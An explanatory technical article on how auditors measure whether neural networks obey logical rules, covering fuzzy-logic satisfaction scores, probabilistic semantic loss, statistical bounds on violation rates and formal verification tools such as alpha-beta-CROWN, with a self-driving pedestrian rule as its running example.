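An auditor often learns more from the separate scores. In the 2016 experiment, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez gave a network facts about smoking, cancer and friendship among 14 people, along with general rules such as "smoking causes cancer" and "friends of smokers smoke". Two of the people smoked and did not have cancer, so no assignment of truth values could satisfy all the facts and rules. After training, "smoking causes cancer" scored 77% and every other general rule scored above 90%. The low score identified one rule that the facts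 contradicted, but the facts also contradicted the friends rule, because some smokers had friends who did not smoke. The friends rule still scored above 90%, probably because most pairs of people are not friends and the rule holds automatically for those pairs.

### Querying a rule that played no part in training

Since the score is only a calculation on outputs, an auditor can compute it for any rule whose symbols have a grounding. Badreddine and colleagues call this a truth query. It requires no further training. For example, the auditor could ask whether the car goes when there is no pedestrian:

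∀x: ¬pedestrian(x) → ¬stop(x)

On the four scenes, this gives scores of 0.905, 0.94, 0.82 and 0.905, and an overall score of 0.861 with p = 5. The pedestrian rule scores 0.576 with the same p. On these frames, the network is better at going when the road is clear than at stopping for people.

Badreddine and colleagues tried such queries on a dataset of crabs, each described by five body measurements. A network learned to label them as blue or orange and as male or female. The knowledge base contained the labelled examples and two general rules, that no crab is both blue and orange and that none is both male and female. During training the researchers queried three further statements:

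- Every blue crab is not orange.
- Every blue crab is orange.
- Every blue crab is male.

The value of the first moved towards true and the values of the other two towards false, as they should.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the query repeated a trained rule with a stricter p. If b and o are the values for blue and orange, "blue implies not orange" evaluates to 1 − b + b(1 − o) = 1 − bo, the same as the trained rule "not both blue and orange". The statement about males is the better test because neither general rule connects colour with sex, so the network had to learn the answer from the examples.

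### Does the rule follow from the knowledge base?

A query result applies only to one set of weights and one list of items. Another network could satisfy the same knowledge base equally well but fail the query, so an auditor may want to know whether *every* network that satisfies the knowledge base must also satisfy the queried rule.

In classical logic, a rule follows from a knowledge base if it is true whenever the whole knowledge base is true. Trained networks rarely reach a score of exactly 1, so Badreddine and colleagues use a threshold q between ½ and 1. In their definition, a rule follows if every grounding that gives the knowledge base a score of at least q also gives the rule a score of at least q.

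In their example, the knowledge base contains one statement, A ∨ B, and the question is whether A follows from it with q = 0.95. It doesn't, because B could be true and A false. In driving terms, "there is a pedestrian or a red light" does not imply "there is a pedestrian". The grounding consists of two adjustable numbers, a and b, both starting at 0. The score of the knowledge base is a + b − ab.

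Badreddine and colleagues first tried training followed by a query. The score's slope is 1 − b for a and 1 − a for b, so an optimiser maximising the score raises both numbers until they equal 1, as happened in all ten runs. A query for A then returns 1, which wrongly suggests that A follows. More runs from the same start would not help.

The better method is refutation, which searches for a counterexample, meaning values that keep the knowledge base's score K above 0.95 while making A as false as possible. The optimiser minimises a, the truth value of A, plus a penalty. If K is below 0.95, the penalty is 10 × (0.95 − K). Otherwise it is 0.05 × (e^(0.95 − K) − 1), a very small negative number.

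| a | b | Score of A ∨ B | a plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.002 |

At first the penalty dominates, so the search raises K. Once K is high enough, lowering a improves the objective, and the search ends at a = 0 and b = 1, the counterexample that training had missed.

Failing to find a counterexample proves less than finding one, because an optimiser can get stuck before it reaches a counterexample that exists. Badreddine and colleagues nevertheless assume that the rule follows if the search finds none. For a set of propositional rules, the kind of solver used to check consistency can determine exactly whether the rule follows in classical logic.

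The threshold also changes which conclusions follow from a knowledge base. Suppose a knowledge base contains two statements about one frame, "there is a pedestrian" and "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops". In classical logic, "the car stops" follows. If "there is a pedestrian" scores 1 and "the car stops" scores 0.93, the conditional also scores 0.93. With p = 2, the knowledge base then scores 0.9505 and passes a threshold of 0.95, but the conclusion fails it with a score of 0.93.

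### Adding up probabilities instead

The probabilistic alternative treats the network's outputs as chances. A value of 0.8 for pedestrian then means an 80% chance that there is a pedestrian in the frame. The score of a rule is the probability that it holds, which the auditor finds by listing every possible assignment of true and false to the symbols, keeping those that satisfy the rule and adding up their probabilities:

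P(rule | frame) = Σ over satisfying assignments w of Π P(wᵢ | frame)

This sum is called the **weighted model count**. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) defines *semantic loss* as the negative logarithm of this count, so a loss of 0 means the rule holds with certainty. Semantic loss is a training penalty and is not used once the network is running. DeepProbLog uses the same kind of sum to make predictions. According to Marconato and colleagues, it adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that agree with a decision.

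In scene 2, three of the four assignments satisfy "pedestrian → stop":

- pedestrian and stop: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- no pedestrian and stop: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06
- no pedestrian and no stop: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

They add up to 0.44, exactly the Real Logic value. The semantic loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.821, compared with 0.046 for scene 1.

The two methods agree here because each symbol occurs only once in the rule, but they can differ when a symbol occurs twice. Suppose the network also returns 0.6 for a red light in scene 2, and the rule is "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, the car stops".

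| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.144 | holds |
| yes | yes | no | 0.336 | broken |
| yes | no | yes | 0.096 | holds |
| yes | no | no | 0.224 | broken |
| no | yes | yes | 0.036 | holds |
| no | yes | no | 0.084 | broken |
| no | no | yes | 0.024 | holds |
| no | no | no | 0.056 | holds |

The rows in which the rule holds add up to 0.356. Real Logic also gives 0.356 if the auditor writes this as one rule. But the auditor could instead write two rules, "a pedestrian implies stop" and "a red light implies stop", and join them with "and". These score 0.44 and 0.58, which multiply to 0.255. Multiplying treats the two rules as separate risks, although both depend on the same decision to stop. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) describes this as an assumption that the clauses are independent.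 The weighted model count is 0.356 for either wording, because both allow the same assignments. Marconato and colleagues count this as an advantage of probabilistic logic. It matters considerably for an audit, because a score should not depend on how someone phrased the rules.

The drawback is the amount of computation. The 41 labels in ROAD-R have about 2.2 trillion possible combinations. Computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, and according to *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) even an approximation with a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. In practice, programs first compile the rule into a compact formula. The eight rows above, for example, reduce to

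0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.356

which is the chance that the car stops, plus the chance that it doesn't stop and has no reason to. Compilation can itself take a lot of computing, and for some rules the result is still enormous. Real Logic avoids the sum because, as *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) puts it, a Logic Tensor Network evaluates a sentence in a single fuzzy interpretation.

### The independence assumption

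Like the result for the earlier braking rule, this one assumes independence, here between "pedestrian" and "stop" given the frame. Without that assumption, the probability of "pedestrian → stop" in scene 2 could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, depending on how strongly the two are correlated. The Kleene-Dienes and Łukasiewicz formulas give the lower and upper limits, respectively.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate the problem with a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. The true probability of obeying this rule is 1 minus the probability that both lights are on. Under independence it becomes 1 − P(red) × P(green). Suppose a system is certain that exactly one light is on but can't tell which. It never breaks the rule, yet with 0.5 for each light the formula gives 0.75. To reach 1, one of the two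 probabilities has to be exactly 0. van Krieken and colleagues prove a general version: an independent model satisfies a rule with certainty only if it fixes some symbols at 0 or 1 and those symbols alone guarantee the rule.

They argue that training on such a score makes networks overconfident. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute this. They say the effect comes from training only on examples that obey the rule, while semantic loss as originally defined also uses examples that break it. When they trained networks on both kinds of example, using 3,200 pairs of handwritten digits to stand for the two lights, they did not observe the effect. This answers the objection about training, at least for this small task, but the score is still 0.75 for a system that never breaks the rule.

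Weighted model counting can also be used when symbols are not independent. *ULLER* (2024), a proposed common language for neuro-symbolic systems, lets the probability of one symbol depend on the values of earlier ones. Suppose the driving network gave a probability of stopping of 0.35 if there is a pedestrian and 0.1 if there isn't. In scene 2 the overall probability of stopping would still be 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.3, but the rule would hold with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.48, compared with 0.44 under independence. An auditor whose network returns only separate probabilities for each symbol can state the independence assumption next to the score, or report the range of possible scores, from 0.3 to 0.5.

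## What a satisfaction score does and does not guarantee

Suppose the driving network scores 0.968 on the rule "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops" over 1,000 frames. A network that never breaks the rule can get this score, and so can one that breaks it in 40% of the frames with a pedestrian. An auditor therefore can't conclude from the score that the car stops for about 97% of pedestrians, or that it is safer than a car whose network scores 0.95. The score also depends on how the auditor averaged the frames, how many of them showed a pedestrian, and which formulas replaced "and" and "if".

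### Averages and rare failures

If a network handles 999 frames perfectly but fails completely on one, assigning a truth value of 1 to "there is a pedestrian" and 0 to "the car stops", Real Logic's "for all" formula gives it a different score for each exponent p.

| Exponent p | Score with one total failure in 1,000 frames |
|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.968 |
| 5 | 0.749 |
| 6 | 0.684 |
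| No upper limit (the minimum) | 0 |

Readers need to know p to interpret any of these scores. Badreddine and colleagues write that a rule with a low p in effect holds "for some" items, and one with a higher p perhaps "for most". The score also depends on the size of the test set. At p = 2, a rule that fails completely on one frame and holds perfectly on the rest scores 0.9 on 100 frames and 0.99 on 10,000. Averaging over many rules also makes a single failure count for less. If one of ROAD-R's 243 rules failed completely and the others held perfectly, the knowledge base would still score 0.936 at p = 2.

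A score does limit how many large errors the sample can contain. If k of the n frames have a value at least e below 1, their errors alone add k × eᵖ to the sum in the formula. For a score S it follows that

k/n ≤ ((1 − S)/e)ᵖ

With S = 0.968 and p = 2, at most one frame in 1,000 can be a total failure (e = 1). But a frame can break the rule with a much smaller error, so more than one frame in 1,000 can break it.

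Scoring "there is" by averaging can give a perfect answer a low score. Badreddine and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits using only the sum of each pair as a label. The rule was that there is a pair of digits that has the right sum and matches the two images. For a sum of 3 there are four candidate pairs, so a network that is certain of the correct pair has values of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. For a sum of 9, with ten candidates, the mean is 0.1. A plain mean was adequate for training, but the researchers concede that the satisfaction value it produces "is not meaningful" for reasoning. With p = 6 the same perfect answers score 0.79 and 0.68, so the score still depends on the number of candidate pairs.

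### Rules whose condition rarely applies

In the three-item example from Badreddine and colleagues, one item that did not meet the condition raised the score from 0.75 to 0.833. The effect is much larger on a realistic test set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 frames show a pedestrian and the car fails to stop in 25 of those 50. If every value is 0 or 1, the mean over all frames is 0.975, while the mean over the frames with a pedestrian is 0.5. The mean over all frames is 1 − cv, where c is the share of frames that meet the condition and v is the share of those in which the car breaks the rule. Adding 9,000 frames of empty motorway would raise it to 0.9975 without any change to the car.

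Training a network on an if-then rule can raise its satisfaction score by making the rule's condition false. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the training data and expected the network to learn what a six looks like from the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6. With existing methods, networks tended to learn never to classify a rotated image as a 9, even when the original was a six. The rule then held for every image, but the network learned nothing about sixes from it. Li and colleagues gave each half of the rule an adjustable weight, so that training could determine for each image which half should make the rule true. Their network reached 98.8% accuracy, about the same as a network trained with all the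 labels.

A guard that relies on the network's own outputs does not reveal this failure, because no image would pass the guard and an empty "for all" scores 1. The auditor can find the failure by comparing the network's outputs with human labels. If the labels mark 50 frames with a pedestrian and the network's value for "pedestrian" exceeds 0.5 in only five of them, a perfect score on those five is no evidence about the other 45.

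### A degree of truth is not a verdict

A frame that breaks the rule can score higher than one that obeys it. If a value of at least 0.5 counts as true, a frame with 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "stop" breaks the rule, and its score under the product formulas is 1 − 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.64. A frame with 0.9 and 0.55 obeys the rule but scores only 1 − 0.9 + 0.495 = 0.595.

The formula used for "if" determines how far the two can diverge. The limits below follow from the five formulas Badreddine and colleagues list.

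| Implication | Value of 0.6 → 0.4 (broken) | Upper limit when the rule is broken | Lower limit when the rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gödel | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goguen | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |
| Reichenbach | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the Kleene-Dienes formula separates violations from compliance at 0.5. With the Reichenbach formula, a value above 0.75 means compliance and a value below 0.5 means a violation, but values in between can mean either. With the Goguen and Łukasiewicz formulas, a violation can produce any value below 1. For example, a frame with 0.51 for "pedestrian" and 0.49 for "stop" violates the rule, but its value is 0.96 with Goguen and 0.98 with Łukasiewicz.

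Under the Reichenbach limit, a violation has an error of at least 0.25, so a score of 0.968 at p = 2 is compatible with up to 16 violations in 1,000 frames. The score would have to exceed 0.992 at p = 2 to rule out any violation in those frames, or 0.99975 if the auditor used the mean.

A network that returns 0.5 for every symbol provides no information, but it scores 0.75 on every Reichenbach rule of the form "if a, then b", whatever the value of p. Even "if there is a pedestrian, there is a pedestrian" scores 0.75. A score of 0.8 on such a rule is therefore only 0.05 above the score of an uninformative network.

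Low scores can also mislead. If a rule joins ten statements with "and" and each has a value of 0.9, all ten round to true, but their product is 0.35. The minimum would give 0.9, and the Łukasiewicz formula for "and" would give 0. Badreddine and colleagues point out that a classifier can be right on every example, but with a confidence of only 0.7, so that its knowledge base scores 0.7. In their test on iris flowers, accuracy came close to 100% but satisfaction rose only to a little over 0.8. These scores combine compliance with confidence, and an auditor usually wants to know each separately.

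The difficulty remains if we treat the values as probabilities. For the frame with 0.6 and 0.4, 0.64 is then the chance that two independent random draws satisfy the rule. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) explains the probability behind semantic loss this way. But a car with a fixed cut-off makes no random draw, so it breaks the rule every time it processes that frame.

### Equivalent rules with different scores

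Splitting a rule in two lowered its score from 0.356 to 0.255 in the earlier example. Guards can also change a score, even between logically equivalent forms of a rule. "If there is a pedestrian, the car stops" is equivalent to "if the car does not stop, there is no pedestrian". On the four scenes scored earlier, the first form, with a guard for pedestrians, had a mean score of 0.625. The second form, with a guard for frames where the car keeps going, uses scenes 2, 3 and 4, where the mean value for "no pedestrian" is 0.683.

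The order of the quantifiers can also matter, as Badreddine and colleagues note. Suppose an auditor has two clips of two frames each, and takes the mean over frames but the minimum over clips. The network fails on frame 1 of clip A and frame 2 of clip B. If the rule begins "for every clip, for every frame", each clip has a mean of 0.5, so the score is 0.5. If it begins "for every frame, for every clip", the minimum over clips is 0 for both frames, so the score is 0.

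Some formulas give a perfect score to a broken rule. In Łukasiewicz logic, a ∨ b is min(a + b, 1). Take the rule "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops or slows down", with values of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.45 each for "stop" and "slow". "Stop or slow" evaluates to 0.9, the same as "pedestrian", so the implication scores 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, there is a pedestrian and the car neither stops nor slows down, which breaks the rule. The product formulas give the same values a score of 0.73.

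Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, checked several of these logics with a proof assistant and found that none has every property they wanted. One reason is a theorem that Varnai and Dimarogonas published in 2020. No formula for "and" can have all of the following properties at once:

- Repeating a statement does not change the value.
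- The grouping of the statements does not matter.
- An improvement in any one statement raises the value of the whole.

Training needs the last of these properties, but most auditors would want the other two, because a score should not fall when someone lists the same rule twice. A formula that works well for training may therefore suit an audit poorly, and auditors are free to use a different one from the developers. The proof assistant also exposed mistakes in how the team's earlier work had scaled comparisons to fit between 0 and 1, so the software that calculates a score needs testing too.

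The same broken frame scores anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 under the five implications, so the auditor should choose the formulas, the wording and p before seeing any results. Otherwise they could easily pick a combination that makes the network look good.

### What a low loss guarantees

Training usually minimizes a number called the loss. A **differentiable logic** translates logical rules into smooth functions that can serve as a loss. Researchers have looked for theorems that would justify using a low loss on test data in place of checking the rule itself. A translation is *sound* if a low enough loss guarantees that the rule holds.

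For DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, a theorem states that the loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022) describes how DL2 translates a comparison t ≤ t′ into max(t − t′, 0) and adds up the losses of statements joined by "and". For example, if the rule is that go must not exceed 0.5 on any of 100 frames with a pedestrian, the loss is the sum of max(go − 0.5, 0) over those frames.

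| Network's values for go | DL2 loss | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 on every frame | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 on one frame, at most 0.5 on the rest | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.501 on every frame | 0.1 | 100 |

A network with a loss of 0.1 can break a rule 100 times as often as one with a loss of 0.5. The loss also depends on units, so a rule about stopping distance has a loss 100 times as large in centimetres as in metres. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, consider a guarantee that applies only at zero loss to be of little use, because the loss is never exactly zero in practice. On a finite test set, an auditor may well see a loss of exactly zero, but counting the violations would give the same answer.

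Li and colleagues translate rules into costs that are meaningful even above zero. They write each rule as clauses joined by "and", and each clause as limits on the network's outputs (v ≤ c) joined by "or". The cost of a clause is the smallest amount by which the outputs exceed one of its limits, and the cost of the rule is the highest cost among its clauses. A cost of 0.1 therefore means that the rule would hold if every limit were 0.1 higher. They also prove that rule A implies rule B exactly when A's cost is at least as high as B's for all possible outputs. Equivalent rules therefore have equal costs, whereas in DL2 repeating a rule doubles its loss.

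The result depends on every comparison being an upper limit. A rule that required both v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 1 could never hold, so it would imply every other rule, yet at v = 0.5 its score would show a violation of only 0.5. The score also describes a single input, so it shows by how much the network misses a limit but not how often.

Capucci and colleagues go further and give every value of the loss a logical meaning. In their quantitative linear logic, a lower number means a truer statement, and the loss can be negative. They define the degree to which a network satisfies a rule at one input as e^(−loss), so a loss of 0 corresponds to 1, a loss of 0.1 to 0.905 and a loss of 2 to 0.135. They build a proof system in which statements can be proved to a degree, and add the network's outputs and the labels as axioms. By their *adequacy* theorem, the rule is provable to exactly the degree e^(−loss).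 Lowering the loss therefore always increases satisfaction in this graded sense.

Most people who ask whether a car obeys a rule don't mean it in this graded sense. A degree of 0.905 does not mean that the network complies in 90.5% of cases. The theorem also covers only propositional rules, evaluated at one input at a time. For a rule about every image in a region, Capucci and colleagues leave the "for every image" part to a separate program, which searches for the worst case but may not find it.

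For yes/no compliance, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, prove that a rule holds exactly when its loss is 0 or less, but only for a "hard" version of the logic in which "and" is the maximum and "or" the minimum. Training uses a smooth version with an adjustable hardness p:

a and b: (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb))

a or b: −(1/p) ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb))

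The smooth and hard versions can disagree. If a and b are both 0.1, both statements are false, yet with p = 5 the smooth loss of "a or b" is −0.039, which would count as true. If both are −0.1, both statements are true, but the smooth loss of "a and b" is 0.039, which would count as false. For one connective at one input, the versions differ by at most (ln 2)/p, or 0.139 here. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous bound linking the loss at test time to satisfaction of the hard rule. They say such a bound would be very valuable because verifying a network takes far more computation than evaluating a loss.

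Capucci and colleagues would reply that the yes/no question is the wrong one. If a rule allows an output to change by at most δ, two almost identical networks can get opposite verdicts because one is just over the limit. This objection is fair when someone chose δ more or less arbitrarily, but it is less convincing for a rule about stopping at a red light, where other drivers rely on the rule being definite. An auditor can report both the verdict and the margin by which the network passed or failed.

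### What a sample can support

Counting violations gives a firmer guarantee than any of these scores. If the true violation rate is r, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A test of 3,000 cases that finds no violations therefore supports a violation rate below 0.1%, and reaching 0.01% takes 30,000 cases. A rate of 0.1% may not be good enough, because a car that meets 200 pedestrians and red lights a day would break the rule about once every five days. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the test finds one violation and 6.3/n if it finds two.

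The cases have to be independent, and frames from the same video are not. ROAD-R has many thousands of frames but only 22 videos. In the extreme case where a network either complies or fails throughout each video, 22 videos without a violation support only the claim that the violation rate is below 13%.

Only cases that meet a specification's condition are evidence of how the network behaves when that condition holds. If 60 of 3,000 frames show a pedestrian and the test finds no violations, the violation rate is below 0.1% across all frames, but the bound for frames with a pedestrian, which presumably matters more for pedestrian safety, is only 5%.

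Testing many rules also weakens the guarantee. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so among 243 rules about 12 limits could be wrong. To be 95% confident that all the limits hold, the auditor has to use about 8.5/n instead of 3/n. For 3,000 cases, that is 0.28% instead of 0.1%.

Testing a network on three thousand frames of dry daylight driving gives no upper limit on how often it will violate the specification in rain at night, or in situations that someone sets up on purpose to make it fail. If engineers retrain the network on the test frames, the auditor needs new ones.

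### What to report beside the score

The violation rate, the worst case, and the number of cases that met the condition make a score much easier to interpret. For example, three audits of the pedestrian rule might each cover 1,000 frames. In audit A, 50 frames show a pedestrian, and the network fails completely on one of them. In audit B, every frame shows a pedestrian, and the network always returns 1 for "pedestrian" and 0.968 for "stop". In audit C, only 20 frames show a pedestrian, and in eight of them the network returns 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "stop". The network fully satisfies the rule in all other frames.

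| | Audit A | Audit B | Audit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at p = 2 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Mean score | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.997 |
| Frames with a pedestrian | 50 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Violations | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Violation rate on those frames | 2% | 0% | 40% |
| 95% upper limit on that rate, if the frames are independent | 9% | 0.3% | 61% |
| Lowest value on any frame | 0 | 0.968 | 0.64 |

The score at p = 2 does not distinguish the three audits, and the mean ranks audit B last although it is the only one without a violation. The lowest value alone would also mislead, since it makes audit C look better than audit A. The auditor should use human labels, where they exist, to count the frames with a pedestrian, and should state the cut-off, because the violation rate at 0.5 may differ from the rate at 0.4.

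The worst-case frame is more useful than its score, because an investigator who looks at the frame may find that the car was right to keep going and an annotator had mislabelled the frame.

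## Proving that a rule holds for every input in a region

Even if the driving network follows the rule on all 3,000 test frames, it may still break it on a frame that differs from one of them by a few shades of grey. Formal verification can check all such frames at once. It searches for an input that breaks the rule, using methods that can also prove that no such input exists.

### From a rule to a search

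The auditor first chooses a region, usually by setting a lower and an upper limit for each input number. For a camera, the region can be all images within ε of a recorded frame. The auditor then negates the rule, so "for every image in the region, go(x) is below 0.5" becomes "there is an image in the region for which go(x) is at least 0.5".

A program then writes the region, the network and the negated rule as one set of conditions, with a variable for the output of every neuron (one unit of a layer). Most of the networks that verifiers handle use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Xie and colleagues encode a ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output h as

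(z ≤ 0 → h = 0) ∧ (z > 0 → h = z)

Finally, a solver looks for values that meet all the conditions. If none exist, the rule holds for every input in the region. If the solver finds some, they include an input that breaks the rule, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. If the solver times out, the rule is neither proved nor disproved.

Many tools search for an input that breaks the rule before they try to prove that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately minimal verifier called SuperSimple that works this way. It starts from points in the region and moves them step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. It attempts a proof only if this search fails.

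How useful a proof is depends largely on the region it covers. In MetaRoom, a set of checks on networks that recognise objects in rooms, the regions cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. For text, a small cube around the numbers that encode a sentence is a poor choice because, as Flinkow and colleagues point out, it may contain no other sentence. In safeNLP, a set of checks on sentence classifiers, each region is instead the smallest box that contains a sentence and several rewordings of it. Most points in such a box still correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be an input that nobody could type.

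### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The region is x₁ from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.2, and the rule is that y is at least −0.1. The verifier has to find a point in the region where y is below −0.1, or show that there is none.

The simplest method computes a range for each quantity, layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.4 and 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lower bound on y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂, or 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. This bound does not prove the rule. It does not disprove it either, because no point in the region gives −0.4, which would require x₁ to be 0.6 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

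A better method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Since both neurons pass their sums on unchanged,

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

and x₂ is never negative, so y is at least 0. That proves the rule for every one of the infinitely many points in the region. Both methods are forms of **bound propagation**, and the second gives a tighter bound because x₁ cancels out.

If the rule required y to be at least 0.1, the search would find a counterexample at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, where both neurons output 0.8 and y is 0.

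### Splitting into cases

The example was easy because neither sum changed sign within the region. If x₁ can instead be anything from 0 to 1, the difference z = x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.2 to 1. No single linear formula then describes h₂ exactly, because h₂ equals z in one part of the region and 0 in the other.

A verifier can replace the neuron with a straight line that is never below it. The line through the two ends of the range gives

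h₂ ≤ (z + 0.2)/1.2

With this bound, y is at least (0.2x₁ + 2.2x₂ − 0.2)/1.2, which has a minimum of −0.167 when both inputs are 0. The rule requires y to be at least −0.1, so the proof narrowly fails. Splitting the region in two fixes this. Where x₁ is at least x₂, y equals 2x₂ as before. Where x₁ is smaller, h₂ is 0 and y equals x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, so the rule holds in both parts.

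| Method on the wider region | Lower bound on y | Is y ≥ −0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges only | −1 | Undecided |
| Linear bounds, no split | −0.167 | Undecided |
| Linear bounds, two cases | 0 | Proved |

To compute an upper bound on y, the verifier needs a line that is never above h₂. It can use any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the upper bound on y is 1.2, and with α = 1 it is 0.4, the true maximum. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically to tighten its bounds, hence the "alpha" in its name. The "beta" refers to a technique that includes the conditions of each case in the bounds.

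With k neurons of uncertain sign, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, splitting a case only if its bounds are too loose and dropping it once they have proved the rule there. This often works well, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially. SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark, consists of logical formulas rewritten as networks with a single hidden layer, so that finding a counterexample amounts to satisfying the formula. Verifying a ReLU network is therefore at least as hard as checking propositional rules for consistency.

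### The aircraft networks

The collision-avoidance networks used earlier as an example of exact rules, called ACAS Xu, are the field's oldest benchmark. They are an experimental, compressed version of a system for unmanned aircraft. The 45 networks each have 300 neurons in six layers, and engineers wrote ten properties that they should satisfy. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2017 along with a solver called Reluplex. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

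By 2025 these checks had become routine. Three tools solved all 186 of them, with a time limit of 116 seconds per check (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

Of the solved checks, the tools proved the property in 139 and found a counterexample in the other 47, so the networks broke the rule in about a quarter of them. A counterexample shows that a violation is possible but not how common violations are. It could be a single point in a region that aircraft rarely enter, so an auditor should also estimate the violation rate on realistic flights.

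### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the competition both reports describe, has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. Alpha-beta-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Thirteen tools competed in 2026, with vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, finishing second and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, third. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex and for years one of the best-known verifiers, does not appear in either year's ranking, although its developers contributed a benchmark.

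In the 2025 main track, alpha-beta-CROWN solved about 95% of the checks. That figure is inflated because 1,080 of the roughly 2,700 checks were on the very small safeNLP networks. Results vary widely across individual benchmarks.

| Networks checked in 2025 | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
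| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Photos in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

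The traffic-sign networks are the closest to the driving example. The rule was only that the predicted sign should stay the same under small changes to the pixels, and alpha-beta-CROWN did not prove it in any of the 45 checks. The three networks were between 82% and 96% accurate on ordinary German test images, but this accuracy was a poor guide to how easily such changes could alter their predictions.

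Whether verification succeeds depends on more than a network's size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool solved all 18 VGG-16 checks. Some of those checks vary only a few pixels, or just one. In the transformer checks, every pixel can change, and the benchmark leaves out images that a quick method could settle. Transformers also multiply quantities that each depend on the input, and they use curved functions that cannot be split into two straight pieces.

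Even the way engineers write a network down can matter. In the first region of the worked example, h₁ has the same value as

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9) − ReLU(0.9 − x₁ − x₂) + 0.9

at every point, but this version has two neurons of uncertain sign where the original had none. A tool called Relusplitter makes verification harder in this general way, by destabilising neurons without changing what the network computes. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 78% of the checks in a 2025 benchmark that mixed such rewritten networks with their originals.

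### What is still out of reach

No network in the 2025 or 2026 competition has more than 138 million parameters, while large language models have billions. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. These tools are far from being able to prove that a modern driving network obeys a rule on every image within a useful distance of a frame. The bounds usually become looser with every layer, and larger regions leave more neurons with an uncertain sign, so the verifier has to check more cases and each case takes longer to compute.

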